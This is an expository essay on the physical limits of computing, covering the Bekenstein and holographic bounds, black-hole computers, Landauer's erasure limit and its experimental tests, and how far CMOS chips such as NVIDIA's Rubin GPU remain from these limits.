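A limit on entropy does not necessarily limit every kind of message. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) study a sender who signals to an accelerating receiver with access to only part of space. In their model, the bound holds for ordinary bits and qubits, but a weaker quantum resource called "zero-bits" can exceed it. Zero-bits let the receiver tell apart any two messages named in advance, but not read the message as a whole. When both sender and receiver are suitably confined, the bound holds for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its memory inside the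 same box is closer to this confined case.

### Why the maximum grows with surface area

The Bekenstein bound rises with energy, so adding mass to the litre would seem to raise its memory without end. Gravity stops this. A litre-sized sphere collapses into a black hole once it contains 4 × 10^25 kilograms, about seven times the mass of the Earth, and any further mass makes the hole larger than a litre. The entropy of a black hole with surface area A corresponds to

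I = A/(4 l_P² ln 2) bits,

where l_P = 1.6 × 10^-35 metres is the Planck length, the scale at which both gravity and quantum effects become strong. For the litre this gives 7 × 10^67 bits.

Gerard 't Hooft argued in 1993 that nothing else in a region can hold more information than a black hole of the same size. *Holography as an Information Principle in Quantum Gravity* (De Haro, Cinti and Corbeel, 2026) retells his reasoning. As hot radiation filling a region gets hotter, its entropy grows as T³ but its energy grows as T⁴, so it has enough energy to collapse while its entropy is still far below that of a black hole of the same size. At that point the radiation's entropy is proportional to only the 3/4 power of the region's surface area. In a litre it would be about 3 × 10^50 bits, 17 orders of magnitude less than the black hole's.

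Under the area formula, the maximum number of bits a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) explains that if the maximum increased with volume, a region that collapsed would suddenly have far fewer possible states than before, and the information in it would be lost for good. The area formula avoids this loss, but it needs care in regions that change quickly, and the physicist Raphael Bousso has reformulated it to cover them. The support is entirely theoretical, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole or detected Hawking radiation from one.

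The maximum number of bits per litre therefore falls as a memory gets larger. If the radius of a sphere doubles, its area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so this maximum halves. For a sphere the size of the Earth, it is 6 × 10^59 bits per litre, a hundred-millionth of the maximum for a single litre. The maximum mass per litre also falls with size. A sphere as dense as water would collapse into a black hole at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, so any larger machine must be less dense than water on average.

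The trend reverses when memory is measured per kilogram. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so a heavier hole stores more bits in each kilogram. The litre-sized hole stores 1.6 × 10^42 bits per kilogram, exactly the Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in a litre. The two figures match because a black hole reaches the bound and the bound is proportional to energy. The bound for one kilogram is therefore the memory that kilogram would have as part of a hole that filled the whole litre, and a kilogram on its own could not come near it.

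### Compressing the kilogram

Lloyd also considers what happens if the kilogram occupies more or less than a litre. Its energy stays the same, so the total rate stays at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory is proportional to the 3/4 power of its radius, so a sphere 10,000 times narrower has a thousandth of the memory. In the smaller sphere, each bit has more energy and flips faster, and signals have less distance to travel. The table applies his formulas to four sizes. The first is so large that the radiation has cooled to 2.9 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space today. The first three rows count only photons.

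| Radius of the kilogram | Memory (bits) | Energy per bit (joules) | Time to flip a bit (seconds) | Time for light to cross (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million kilometres | 4 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^-23 | 8 × 10^-12 | 49 |
| 6.2 centimetres (one litre) | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^-20 | 4 × 10^-10 |
| 1 micrometre | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^-11 | 1 × 10^-23 | 7 × 10^-15 |
| 1.5 × 10^-27 metres (black hole) | 4 × 10^16 | 2.3 | 7 × 10^-35 | 2 × 10^-35 |

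The times in the last two columns determine which tasks suit the machine. In the litre, a bit can flip ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. Distant parts must therefore work mostly on their own, so the machine is good only for tasks that split into many independent pieces. Compression narrows the difference between the two times. For the black hole, the crossing time in the table is the time light takes to travel halfway around its edge, which is about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip. Every bit can then affect every other within a single step, which suits tasks with a long chain of dependent steps.

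To become a black hole, one kilogram of matter would have to be squeezed to a radius more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's, and no known process could do this. Just before the collapse, the radiation formula gives only about 10^12 bits. When the black hole forms, the memory rises again to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly the Bekenstein bound for that radius. The energy per bit is then 2.3 joules, enough to lift an apple more than two metres.

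Such a hole has a temperature of 1.2 × 10^23 kelvin and evaporates almost at once, releasing as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb. *Possible explanation of primordial ⁷Li deficit* (2026), a study of black holes in the early universe, gives a formula for the lifetime of small holes that emit about a hundred types of particles. For a one-kilogram hole, the lifetime is 1.6 × 10^-19 seconds, less time than light needs to cross an atom. The simpler formula that Reilly and Lloyd use gives 8 × 10^-17 seconds, largely because it leaves out most of those particles. Over the shorter lifetime, the hole could perform about 6 × 10^31 operations, allowing for its slowdown as it loses mass. The 2026 AI rack would need about 8,000 years to perform as many bit operations.

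### Getting an answer out of a black hole

The operations are useful only if their result escapes the black hole. In Hawking's original calculation, the radiation is purely thermal and depends on the hole's mass but not on what fell in, so a computation inside would end in random noise. This conflicts with quantum mechanics, in which the final state of an isolated system always determines its initial state. In 1997 Hawking and Kip Thorne bet John Preskill that black holes destroy information. Hawking conceded in 2004, but Thorne did not.

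A black-hole computer can work only if Preskill is right that information escapes from black holes. The radiation must carry the information out in scrambled form, and Page worked out the pattern it should follow. At first, each emitted particle is entangled with the hole and looks random. After about half the evaporation, later particles become correlated with earlier ones, and the randomness of the radiation as a whole begins to decline. *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) reports that recent calculations reproduce this pattern from gravity and quantum theory, but still describes the information paradox as the deepest open problem in its field. The calculations make it more plausible that information escapes, but they do not provide a way to read it.

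Reilly and Lloyd use this work to revisit the idea. They calculate a black hole's free energy, which is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and find that it is exactly mc²/2 for any mass. They conclude that half the hole's energy is available for computation, or 4.5 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram, while the other half drives the random fluctuations of the Hawking radiation.

This result fits poorly with their own definitions. They measure the work a system can do by how much its free energy exceeds its equilibrium value, and a black hole with maximum entropy has no excess. Usable memory, which they define as maximum entropy minus actual entropy, is also zero for such a hole. The operator could use any of its 10^16 bits only by knowing the exact state of the matter that formed the hole and choosing that state to encode the program.

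Reilly and Lloyd themselves doubt that anyone could do this. The hole performs about 10^15 operations for every bit it can store, and each error adds entropy that takes up memory. Unless errors are rarer than about one in 10^15 operations, they fill the memory before the computation ends, and the hole has no room for the spare bits needed to correct them. The tolerable error rate falls in inverse proportion to the square of the hole's mass. Even an error-free computation would leave its result scattered across all the radiation. Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson have argued that black holes scramble information much as a strong cipher does, so reading the answer might take far more computing than producing it did.

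## The heat released when information is erased

Errors fill up a black-hole computer because the disorder they create cannot leave it. An ordinary computer can release disorder into its surroundings as heat. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation at temperature T must release about k_B T of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that only operations that erase information must release heat. His minimum of k_B T ln 2 per erased bit is called the Landauer limit, and the claim that no device can release less is called Landauer's principle.

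### A particle in a two-sided box

A single gas molecule in a box can store one bit. The box is in a room at temperature T and has a removable partition across the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. To do this, an operator removes the partition so that the molecule can move through the whole box, then slowly pushes a piston from the right-hand end to the middle and puts the partition back.

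The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and in a volume V its average pressure is k_B T/V. Halving the volume therefore takes the work

W = ∫ (k_B T/V) dV = k_B T ln 2,

with the integral running from half the box to the whole box. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the start. All the work has passed through the walls into the room as heat.

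The second law of thermodynamics gives the same result for every kind of memory, as Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto explain in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k_B ln 2, and erasing it reduces that entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k_B ln 2, which at temperature T requires k_B T ln 2 of heat. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that the surroundings could in principle gain this entropy without heat if the memory passes on another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead of energy.

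If the operator knows that the molecule is on the right, moving it to the left need not take any energy, because the operator can turn the box around instead of compressing the gas. But the operator then has a record of the bit somewhere else, and erasing that record takes the same minimum energy.

Turning the box around is a NOT operation. The input can always be recovered from the output, so the Landauer limit does not apply. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs. If the inputs are random, two bits of entropy go in and only 0.81 come out. A gate that keeps no other record must therefore release at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit as heat. A gate that kept its inputs would not have to release this heat, and in principle whole computers could work without erasing anything.

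### Why cooling does not lower the bill

At 300 kelvins the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and at 3 kelvins it is 2.9 × 10^-23. A computer in a very cold box might therefore seem to need a hundredth of the energy, but something has to carry the heat out of the box. To move an amount of heat Q from 3 kelvins up to a room at 300, even a perfect refrigerator needs the work

Q × (300/3 − 1) = 99 Q.

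The room receives the original heat plus this work, or 100 Q in all. That is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, exactly the energy needed to erase the bit at room temperature. With a perfect refrigerator, cooling to any other temperature gives the same total, but real refrigerators need several times more work.

Cooling can still save energy if it reduces losses unrelated to the Landauer limit, such as those from the resistance of wires. A computer in deep space could also release its heat into its cold surroundings without a refrigerator.

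### The cost of speed

The piston reaches the Landauer limit only if it moves infinitely slowly. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work needed to erase a bit within a time τ. Their model memory is a particle that diffuses back and forth in a potential with two wells, one for each value of the bit. The least work W satisfies

ln 2 + Var(x)/2Dτ ≤ W/k_B T ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/Dτ,

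where Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure and D measures how quickly it diffuses. The extra cost is therefore inversely proportional to the time allowed, so erasing a bit twice as fast doubles it.

The rule follows from friction. The drag on a slowly moving particle is proportional to its speed, and the work against drag is the force times the distance. Covering the same distance in half the time therefore doubles the force and the work. The two ends of the formula differ by a factor of four because a fast procedure has to push the particle only just past the midpoint between the wells, half as far as a slow procedure moves it. Halving both the distance and the speed cuts the loss to a quarter.

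How much this matters depends on the particle. For a plastic or glass bead with a radius of one micrometre, moved one micrometre through water, Var(x)/D is about one second, so erasing a bit in much less than a second releases much more heat than the minimum. For an electron moved a tenth of a micrometre through silicon, Var(x)/D is about 10^-12 seconds, and erasing a bit within a nanosecond would add only about a thousandth of k_B T. This figure is an ideal, because the best procedures need complete control over the shape of the potential, including sudden jumps. Proesmans and colleagues expect real devices only to approximate these procedures.

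Quantum effects may also set a minimum time for erasure. For a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single electron-like particle, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, find signs that erasure takes at least about ħ/k_B T. This is 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds at room temperature and a hundred times longer at 3 kelvins.

In the memory of present computers, erasing information more slowly releases more heat, contrary to the rule that slower erasure releases less. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat rises in proportion to the duration of the erasure. This is probably because such a cell draws current the whole time, so a longer erasure wastes more energy.

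### The cost of reliability

A memory also has to hold its bit against thermal noise. In Bérut and colleagues' apparatus, a bead crosses a barrier of 2.2 k_B T between the wells about once every 10 seconds, while a barrier of 8 k_B T holds it for about 3,000 seconds. The holding time grows exponentially with barrier height, so a fairly modest increase in energy makes accidental changes extremely rare.

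Whether a computer loses this energy at each step depends on how it controls the memory. Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, study control signals that look the same forwards and backwards in time, like the square-wave clock signal of a processor. At the microscopic level, a process that releases heat Q is more likely than its exact reverse, under reversed signals, by a factor of e^(Q/k_B T). If the signal is symmetric, the reversed signal is the same signal. An erasure should nearly always turn 1 into 0, but should turn 0 into 1 with a probability of at most ε. Turning a 1 into a 0 must therefore release at least about

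k_B T ln(1/ε).

A bit that was already 0 escapes this cost, so the average for random bits is half as much.

At an error probability of 10^-15, the average energy required is 17 k_B T, or 7 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature, which is 25 times the Landauer limit. The AI rack of 2026, with its 2.5 × 10^20 bit operations per second, would still make 250,000 errors per second. Reducing the probability to 10^-25 would leave about two errors a day. The average energy would rise to 29 k_B T, about 42 times the limit, so making ten billion times fewer errors takes only two thirds more energy.

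NOT avoids this heat because applying it twice restores the original bit. Some operations that erase nothing still release it, such as one that turns 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and 2 into 0. The heat comes from the symmetric control signal, so a machine with suitably asymmetric control could avoid it.

Present chips seem to need a lot of extra energy to be reliable. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a dependable transistor needs an energy barrier of 4 × 10^-20 to 4 × 10^-19 joules, and that ordinary transistors lose most of this energy as heat whenever they discharge.

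A computer can also tolerate errors and correct them afterwards. Each correction moves the entropy of the error into the surroundings, and Reilly and Lloyd put the heat released at k_B T times the entropy that the errors add. If one operation in a hundred goes wrong, the heat is at least 0.056 k_B T per operation, about a twelfth of the Landauer limit. This minimum falls nearly in proportion to the error rate, but no computer with noise can avoid it.

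### Measuring the heat of one bit

Bérut and colleagues published the first direct measurement of the heat released by erasing information in 2012. They used a laser to trap a silica bead with a radius of one micrometre in water. The laser jumped between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times per second, too fast for the bead to follow, which effectively created two potential wells that served as 0 and 1.

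To erase the bit, they lowered the laser power from 48 to 15 milliwatts, which reduced the barrier from 8 to 2.2 k_B T. They then moved the whole water cell, so that the flow dragged the bead towards the 0 well with steadily increasing force. After that, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times per second, and they calculated the heat by multiplying the drag force by the bead's movement. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

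The average heat fell as the drag was lengthened from 5 to 40 seconds. It fit the formula A + B/τ, where τ is the drag's duration. The best fit gave A = 0.72 k_B T, close to the expected k_B T ln 2, or 0.69 k_B T. B was about 8 k_B T seconds, so a 5-second erasure released more than three times the Landauer limit on average. The limit applies only to the average heat. In some single runs, random kicks from the water happened to push the bead the right way, so the erasure released less heat than the limit or, in a few cases, absorbed heat.

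The experiment has some weak points. Its averages include only the runs in which the bead ended in the 0 well, typically at least 95 percent of them. When erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum falls to

k_B T [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

In one series of 40-second runs, only about 80 percent succeeded, which lowered the theoretical minimum heat to 0.19 k_B T. The average over all runs was 0.26 k_B T, still above that minimum. Bérut and colleagues did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated by simulation at a tenth of the limit.

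Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). Their trap tracks the particle and applies forces that imitate wells, so the experimenters can choose the wells' shape freely. Their results also agreed with the principle. Proesmans and colleagues later compared both experiments with the best possible procedures. For slow erasure, the energy used beyond the Landauer limit was 5.7 times the necessary minimum in the 2012 experiment and 3.1 times in the 2014 one.

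Magnetic bits, which are closer to computer hardware than beads in water, give similar results. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues measured a loss of about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules when they switched a tiny magnet at room temperature, less than one and a half times the limit. Two years later Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits stored in magnetic molecules at one kelvin, at high speed and with the minimum energy loss. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) also reviews tests with trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting circuits.

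Another way to test the limit is to process a bit without erasing it. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge slowly through a resistor without losing any known information. The energy loss was far less than k_B T ln 2, which supports the claim that this minimum applies to erasure rather than to every operation.

The most elaborate recent experiment erases no bits at all. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, held two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, 49 micrometres long, close enough for atoms to tunnel between them. They raised a barrier within about two milliseconds to stop the tunnelling and followed the changes for up to 65 milliseconds. For each measurement they released the atoms, let the clouds overlap as they fell, and used the interference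 pattern to reconstruct the quantum state. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and tested an equation that extends Landauer's principle:

energy gained by the environment/k_B T + change in the system's entropy = change in correlations + change in the environment's distance from equilibrium.

Entropy here is in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2. If the environment starts in thermal equilibrium and without correlations to the system, both terms on the right start at zero and can never become negative. The environment must then gain energy of at least k_B T times the entropy the system loses, which is Landauer's principle. In the experiment, the two sides of the equation agreed well with each other and with calculations from quantum field theory. Most of the change came from growing correlations between the system and the environment, and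 very little from energy flowing into the environment. Since the equation holds for any isolated quantum system, the result mainly confirms that physicists can measure these quantities in a gas of thousands of atoms, and does not test the minimum heat released by erasing a bit.

### Norton's objection and the replies

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that the standard proofs establish the principle. In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) he objects to assigning an entropy of k_B ln 2 to a bit just because nobody knows its value. With the partition in place, the molecule is confined to one half of the box. A box that holds a 0 has the same thermodynamic entropy as a box that holds a 1, and in his view a mixed collection of such boxes has no extra entropy per box. He traces the heat to the first step of the procedure, when the operator removes the partition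 and the molecule spreads freely into the empty half. This creates entropy, which the piston later removes from the box. On this view, the proof shows that one procedure releases k_B T ln 2 of heat, but not that every procedure must.

Norton also argues that physicists use the principle circularly. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work. Physicists usually explain that the demon cannot break the second law because it must eventually erase its memory of the molecules, which takes at least as much work as the temperature difference could supply. But a proof of Landauer's principle that assumes the second law cannot be used to defend that law.

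Charles Bennett, also of IBM and the main author of the memory explanation, largely accepted the second point in 2003, agreeing that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He still found it useful for explaining where a demon fails.

Other replies do not assume the second law. Reilly and Lloyd rely on the reversibility of the microscopic laws of physics, under which two different states of an isolated system can never merge into one. If a procedure leaves the memory in the same state whether it held 0 or 1, the surroundings must end up in a different state in each case. The equation from the cold-atom experiment gives the corresponding amount of heat, and its derivation assumes only quantum mechanics and surroundings that start in thermal equilibrium.

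This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. It does not fully answer Norton's point about entropy, because the equation still describes an unknown bit with probabilities and gives only an average over many erasures. The average is enough for a computer, because a chip applies the same procedure to billions of bits without knowing their values in advance, and its electricity consumption depends on the total. Norton's objection therefore matters more for the foundations of thermodynamics than for the efficiency of machines.

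Another criticism is that erasure may require more energy than the limit. Norton argued in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that thermal fluctuations make it impossible to carry out a molecular-scale procedure without additional losses. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that the experiments count the heat from the particle but leave out the work of controlling its wells, which should be at least several k_B T. In the 2012 experiment, the 15-milliwatt laser that formed the wells delivered about 0.45 joules during a 30-second erasure, more than 10^20 times the Landauer limit. The experiments show that the memory itself can come close to the limit, but nobody has built a complete machine that does.

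### How far LineShine is from the limit

LineShine uses 1.9 × 10^-11 joules per FP64 operation, based on the 52 gigaflop/s per watt that TOP500 reports. That is 6.7 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Much of this ratio is due to an FP64 operation being a much larger task than erasing one bit.

The estimate used so far, 10^4 bit operations per FP64 operation, can be checked against chip designs in two ways. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a lean four-bit multiplier and expect the number to grow with the square of the word length. A multiplier for the 53 binary digits of an FP64 number would then have about 53,000 transistors. If a tenth of them switch at each step, which is typical, each multiplication takes about 5,000 switches. The test chip in *FPnew* (2020) has the equivalent of 160,000 simple gates in its multiply-add units for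 five number formats. If a tenth of these switched for each multiply-add, which counts as two FLOPs, there would be 8,000 switches per FLOP.

At 10^4 bit operations per FLOP, LineShine uses 1.9 × 10^-15 joules for each bit operation, about 670,000 times the Landauer limit. The number of bit operations accounts for a factor of 10,000 in the original ratio, or four of its nearly ten orders of magnitude. The rest is real inefficiency relative to the limit. The arithmetic unit of the *FPnew* chip alone uses 26.7 × 10^-12 joules per FP64 multiply-add, which at 8,000 gate switches per FLOP is nearly 600,000 times the limit per switch, so networks and cooling are not the main source of the inefficiency.

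Even the factor of 10,000 depends more on how chips do arithmetic than on what the arithmetic requires. A multiply-add turns three 64-bit numbers into one, so discarding the inputs erases only about 128 bits, or 64 per FLOP. Nearly all the other bits erased are intermediate results inside the circuit. LineShine uses about a hundred million times the minimum energy needed to erase 64 bits per FLOP.

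Reliability explains a small part of the factor of 670,000. With an ordinary symmetric clock and an error probability of 10^-25, each erasure releases at least 42 times the Landauer limit. The remaining factor of about 16,000 comes from how silicon chips store and move charge and from the power the rest of the machine consumes.

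## How much more efficient silicon chips can become

Nearly all chips today use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), in which every logic gate combines two opposite kinds of transistor. A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. In a NOT gate, one transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. One of them is always off, so almost no current flows while the gate is idle, and the gate uses energy mainly when its output changes.

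The output runs through a wire to the next transistors. The wire and the control terminals of these transistors act as a capacitor, which holds a charge of CV at a voltage V, where C is its capacitance. A full capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. To write a 1, the power supply delivers this charge at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². The capacitor stores half of this energy. The other half turns into heat, because the capacitor starts empty and the voltage difference drives the current through the transistor's resistance. When the gate next writes a 0, the charge flows to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. A transistor with less resistance would not reduce the loss, since a stronger current would flow for a shorter time. Circuits that change their voltages gradually can recover part of the energy, but ordinary CMOS switches abruptly and loses all of it.

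Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that the control terminal of a state-of-the-art transistor has a capacitance of 6.4 × 10^-17 farads. At 0.7 volts, the terminal holds about 280 electrons. Charging and discharging it takes 3 × 10^-17 joules, or up to 5 × 10^-17 joules with stray capacitance. This is more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit, but only a few percent of the energy that LineShine uses per bit operation.

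### Losses in transistors, wires and idle circuits

In their 2023 study, Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that CMOS could need for one FP4 operation. They start with the switching of transistors, which takes

E = Q_S × N_T,

where Q_S is the heat per switch and N_T the number of switches per operation. For the lowest achievable Q_S, they allow anything from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum for reliable logic at about 100 k_B T, or 4 × 10^-19 joules, which falls within this range and is about a hundredth of what present transistors use.

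The lower bound of 30 for N_T assumes that a tenth of the 300 transistors in a four-bit multiplier switch at each step. The upper bound of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits and other overhead multiply the number by ten. Such overhead seems realistic given the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 transistors of a plain 16-bit multiplier.

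Charging the wires takes

E = C_L × L × N × V²,

where C_L is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire and N the number of wires charged per operation. C_L has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007, because shrinking a wire and its surroundings together hardly changes it. Making only the wire thinner raises its resistance and delays the signal. Even replacing the silicon dioxide between the wires with empty space would reduce the capacitance only fourfold. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold reduction at best.

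The H100's power consumption suggests that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates. If this ratio holds, the wire per transistor would fall to 190 nanometres at the gate spacing that an industry roadmap projects for 2037, and to 12.5 nanometres with the smallest transistors that silicon might allow. Each switch charges at least one wire, so N has the same range as N_T.

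Voltage has a large effect because switching energy rises with its square. In theory, a CMOS gate can work at 36 millivolts at room temperature, but at that voltage a transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off. Each additional 60 millivolts raises this ratio at most tenfold. Ho and colleagues consider supplies between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

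The third loss is leakage, the small current that flows through transistors that are off. If a chip has n transistors that each leak a current I, and it performs R operations per second, the loss per operation is

E = nIV/R.

Older flat transistors leaked about 10^-8 amperes each. At that rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 of the chip's 700 watts. In newer transistors, the gate covers a thin fin of silicon on several sides and controls the current much better. These transistors can leak as little as 2 × 10^-13 amperes each, for a total of a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their final sum.

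This seems safe at present voltages but doubtful at the lowest ones Ho and colleagues consider. At 0.1 volts, a transistor carries less than 50 times as much current when on as it leaks when off, and most transistors in a chip are off at any moment. In tests of small circuits that they cite, energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, because below that leakage outweighs the savings. According to another study they cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage low and 0.3 drives enough current. Chips also switch more slowly at low voltage, so they can perform more operations per joule but fewer per second per kilogram.

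### The estimated limit for CMOS

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FP4 operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A chip could perform between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FP4 operations per joule if only switching used energy, and between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 if only the wires did. Ho and colleagues give a lower range for the wires, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, apparently because they multiplied by V instead of V² in that calculation. Their formula for the final estimate uses V².

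To combine the two losses, they repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, giving equal ratios equal probability. They also allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities, since a change that shortens wires might, for example, raise their capacitance. The results centre on 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

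At this limit, an FP4 operation takes 2.1 × 10^-16 joules. Assuming 100 bit operations per FP4 operation, each bit operation would still release about 740 times the Landauer limit. Wires and transistors contribute about equally, at roughly 5 × 10^-17 joules each in the middle of their ranges. If the supply voltage could not fall below 0.5 volts, the middle value for the wires would be four times higher.

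The estimate covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and lose their switching energy as heat. It does not apply to optical links, analog circuits, computing inside memory, or circuits that recover their switching energy.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the minimum for CMOS at around 10^-13 joules per operation, nearly 500 times the limit above, and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. The two figures may differ because they assume different precisions. Ho and colleagues expect energy to grow with the square of the number of bits, which gives 5 × 10^-14 joules for an FP64 operation. A minimum of 10^-13 joules is certainly too high for FP4, because chips of 2026 already use less.

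### How much room a 2026 chip has left

Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule. By their rule, an FP16 operation needs 16 times the energy of an FP4 operation, so the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 3.5 × 10^16 dense FP4 operations per second, and 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives its power as roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That is 1.9 × 10^13 operations per joule, or 5 × 10^-14 joules per operation, which leaves room for about a 240-fold improvement in efficiency. The one-standard-deviation range is 50 to 1,200. For the complete rack, which also powers CPUs and network chips, the central estimate is about 420.

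In FP16, the same GPU performs 2.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, which leaves room for only a 130-fold gain. The two results differ because Rubin performs about nine times as many FP4 as FP16 operations per second, while the squared rule would give sixteen. Some of the 240-fold gain would therefore come from building FP4 circuits with less overhead.

Lower precision can make chips only slightly more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, number formats have little or no room to shrink further. The CMOS limit already assumes four-bit numbers.

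### The energy of moving data

Ho and colleagues treat the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip, but many numbers have to come from memory chips about a centimetre away. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) explains that a longer wire has proportionally more capacitance and often needs amplifiers, so the energy per bit grows at least in proportion to distance and sometimes much faster. In the paper's figures, the energy of an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 × 10^-12 to 1.3 × 10^-12 joules between two chip generations, while reading 64 bits from ordinary memory stayed at 1.3 × 10^-9 joules. Reading 64 bits from the faster memory stacks beside AI processors takes 2.5 to 4.5 × 10^-10 joules, still about 200 to 350 times as much as an FP32 operation on the newer generation.

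At the lower of these values, reading a bit takes 4 × 10^-12 joules. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, which would take about 600 watts, a third of the GPU's power. Its memory is newer and may need less. But if reading memory still took 600 watts and all other losses vanished, the chip would become only three times as efficient on work that uses its full memory speed.

A processor can save much of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it. Fetching a four-bit number takes as much energy as about 300 FP4 operations on Rubin. The same energy would power 75,000 operations at the CMOS limit. Training a neural network involves multiplying large matrices, so the processor can reuse each number often. When a model writes text for a single user, each stored number is used in only one multiplication per word or word fragment, and the processor can reuse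 it only by serving many users at once.

Recent gains in useful work also depend heavily on data movement. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that on tasks for AI agents, the Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the output per megawatt of its predecessor. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than tenfold in a later benchmark round. Peak FP4 operations per joule rose only about two- to threefold between the two GPU generations, so most of the improvement must have come from keeping the processors busy, through faster memory and links and better software. Such gains can continue until the processors work near their peak rate, and they do not raise the CMOS limit.

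### Stacking, optical links and new devices

Stacking memory directly on top of logic would shorten the connections between them from about a centimetre to micrometres. The wires within the memory would remain, and stacks trap heat between their layers. Lee and Bruck cite the company UPMEM, which puts small processors inside memory chips. By UPMEM's own figures, this reduces the energy of a 64-bit operation from 3 × 10^-9 to 1.7 × 10^-10 joules, most of which still goes into moving data. Tests by others found that it used 11 to 20 percent less energy on some database tasks and 58 percent more on others.

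Optical links save energy over longer distances. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 network switch converts electrical signals to light beside the switch chip, and Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* describes it as five times as power-efficient as earlier models. LineShine uses about 11 of its 42 megawatts outside its processors. Even if all of that went to the network, a fivefold gain in efficiency would cut the machine's total power use by only about a fifth.

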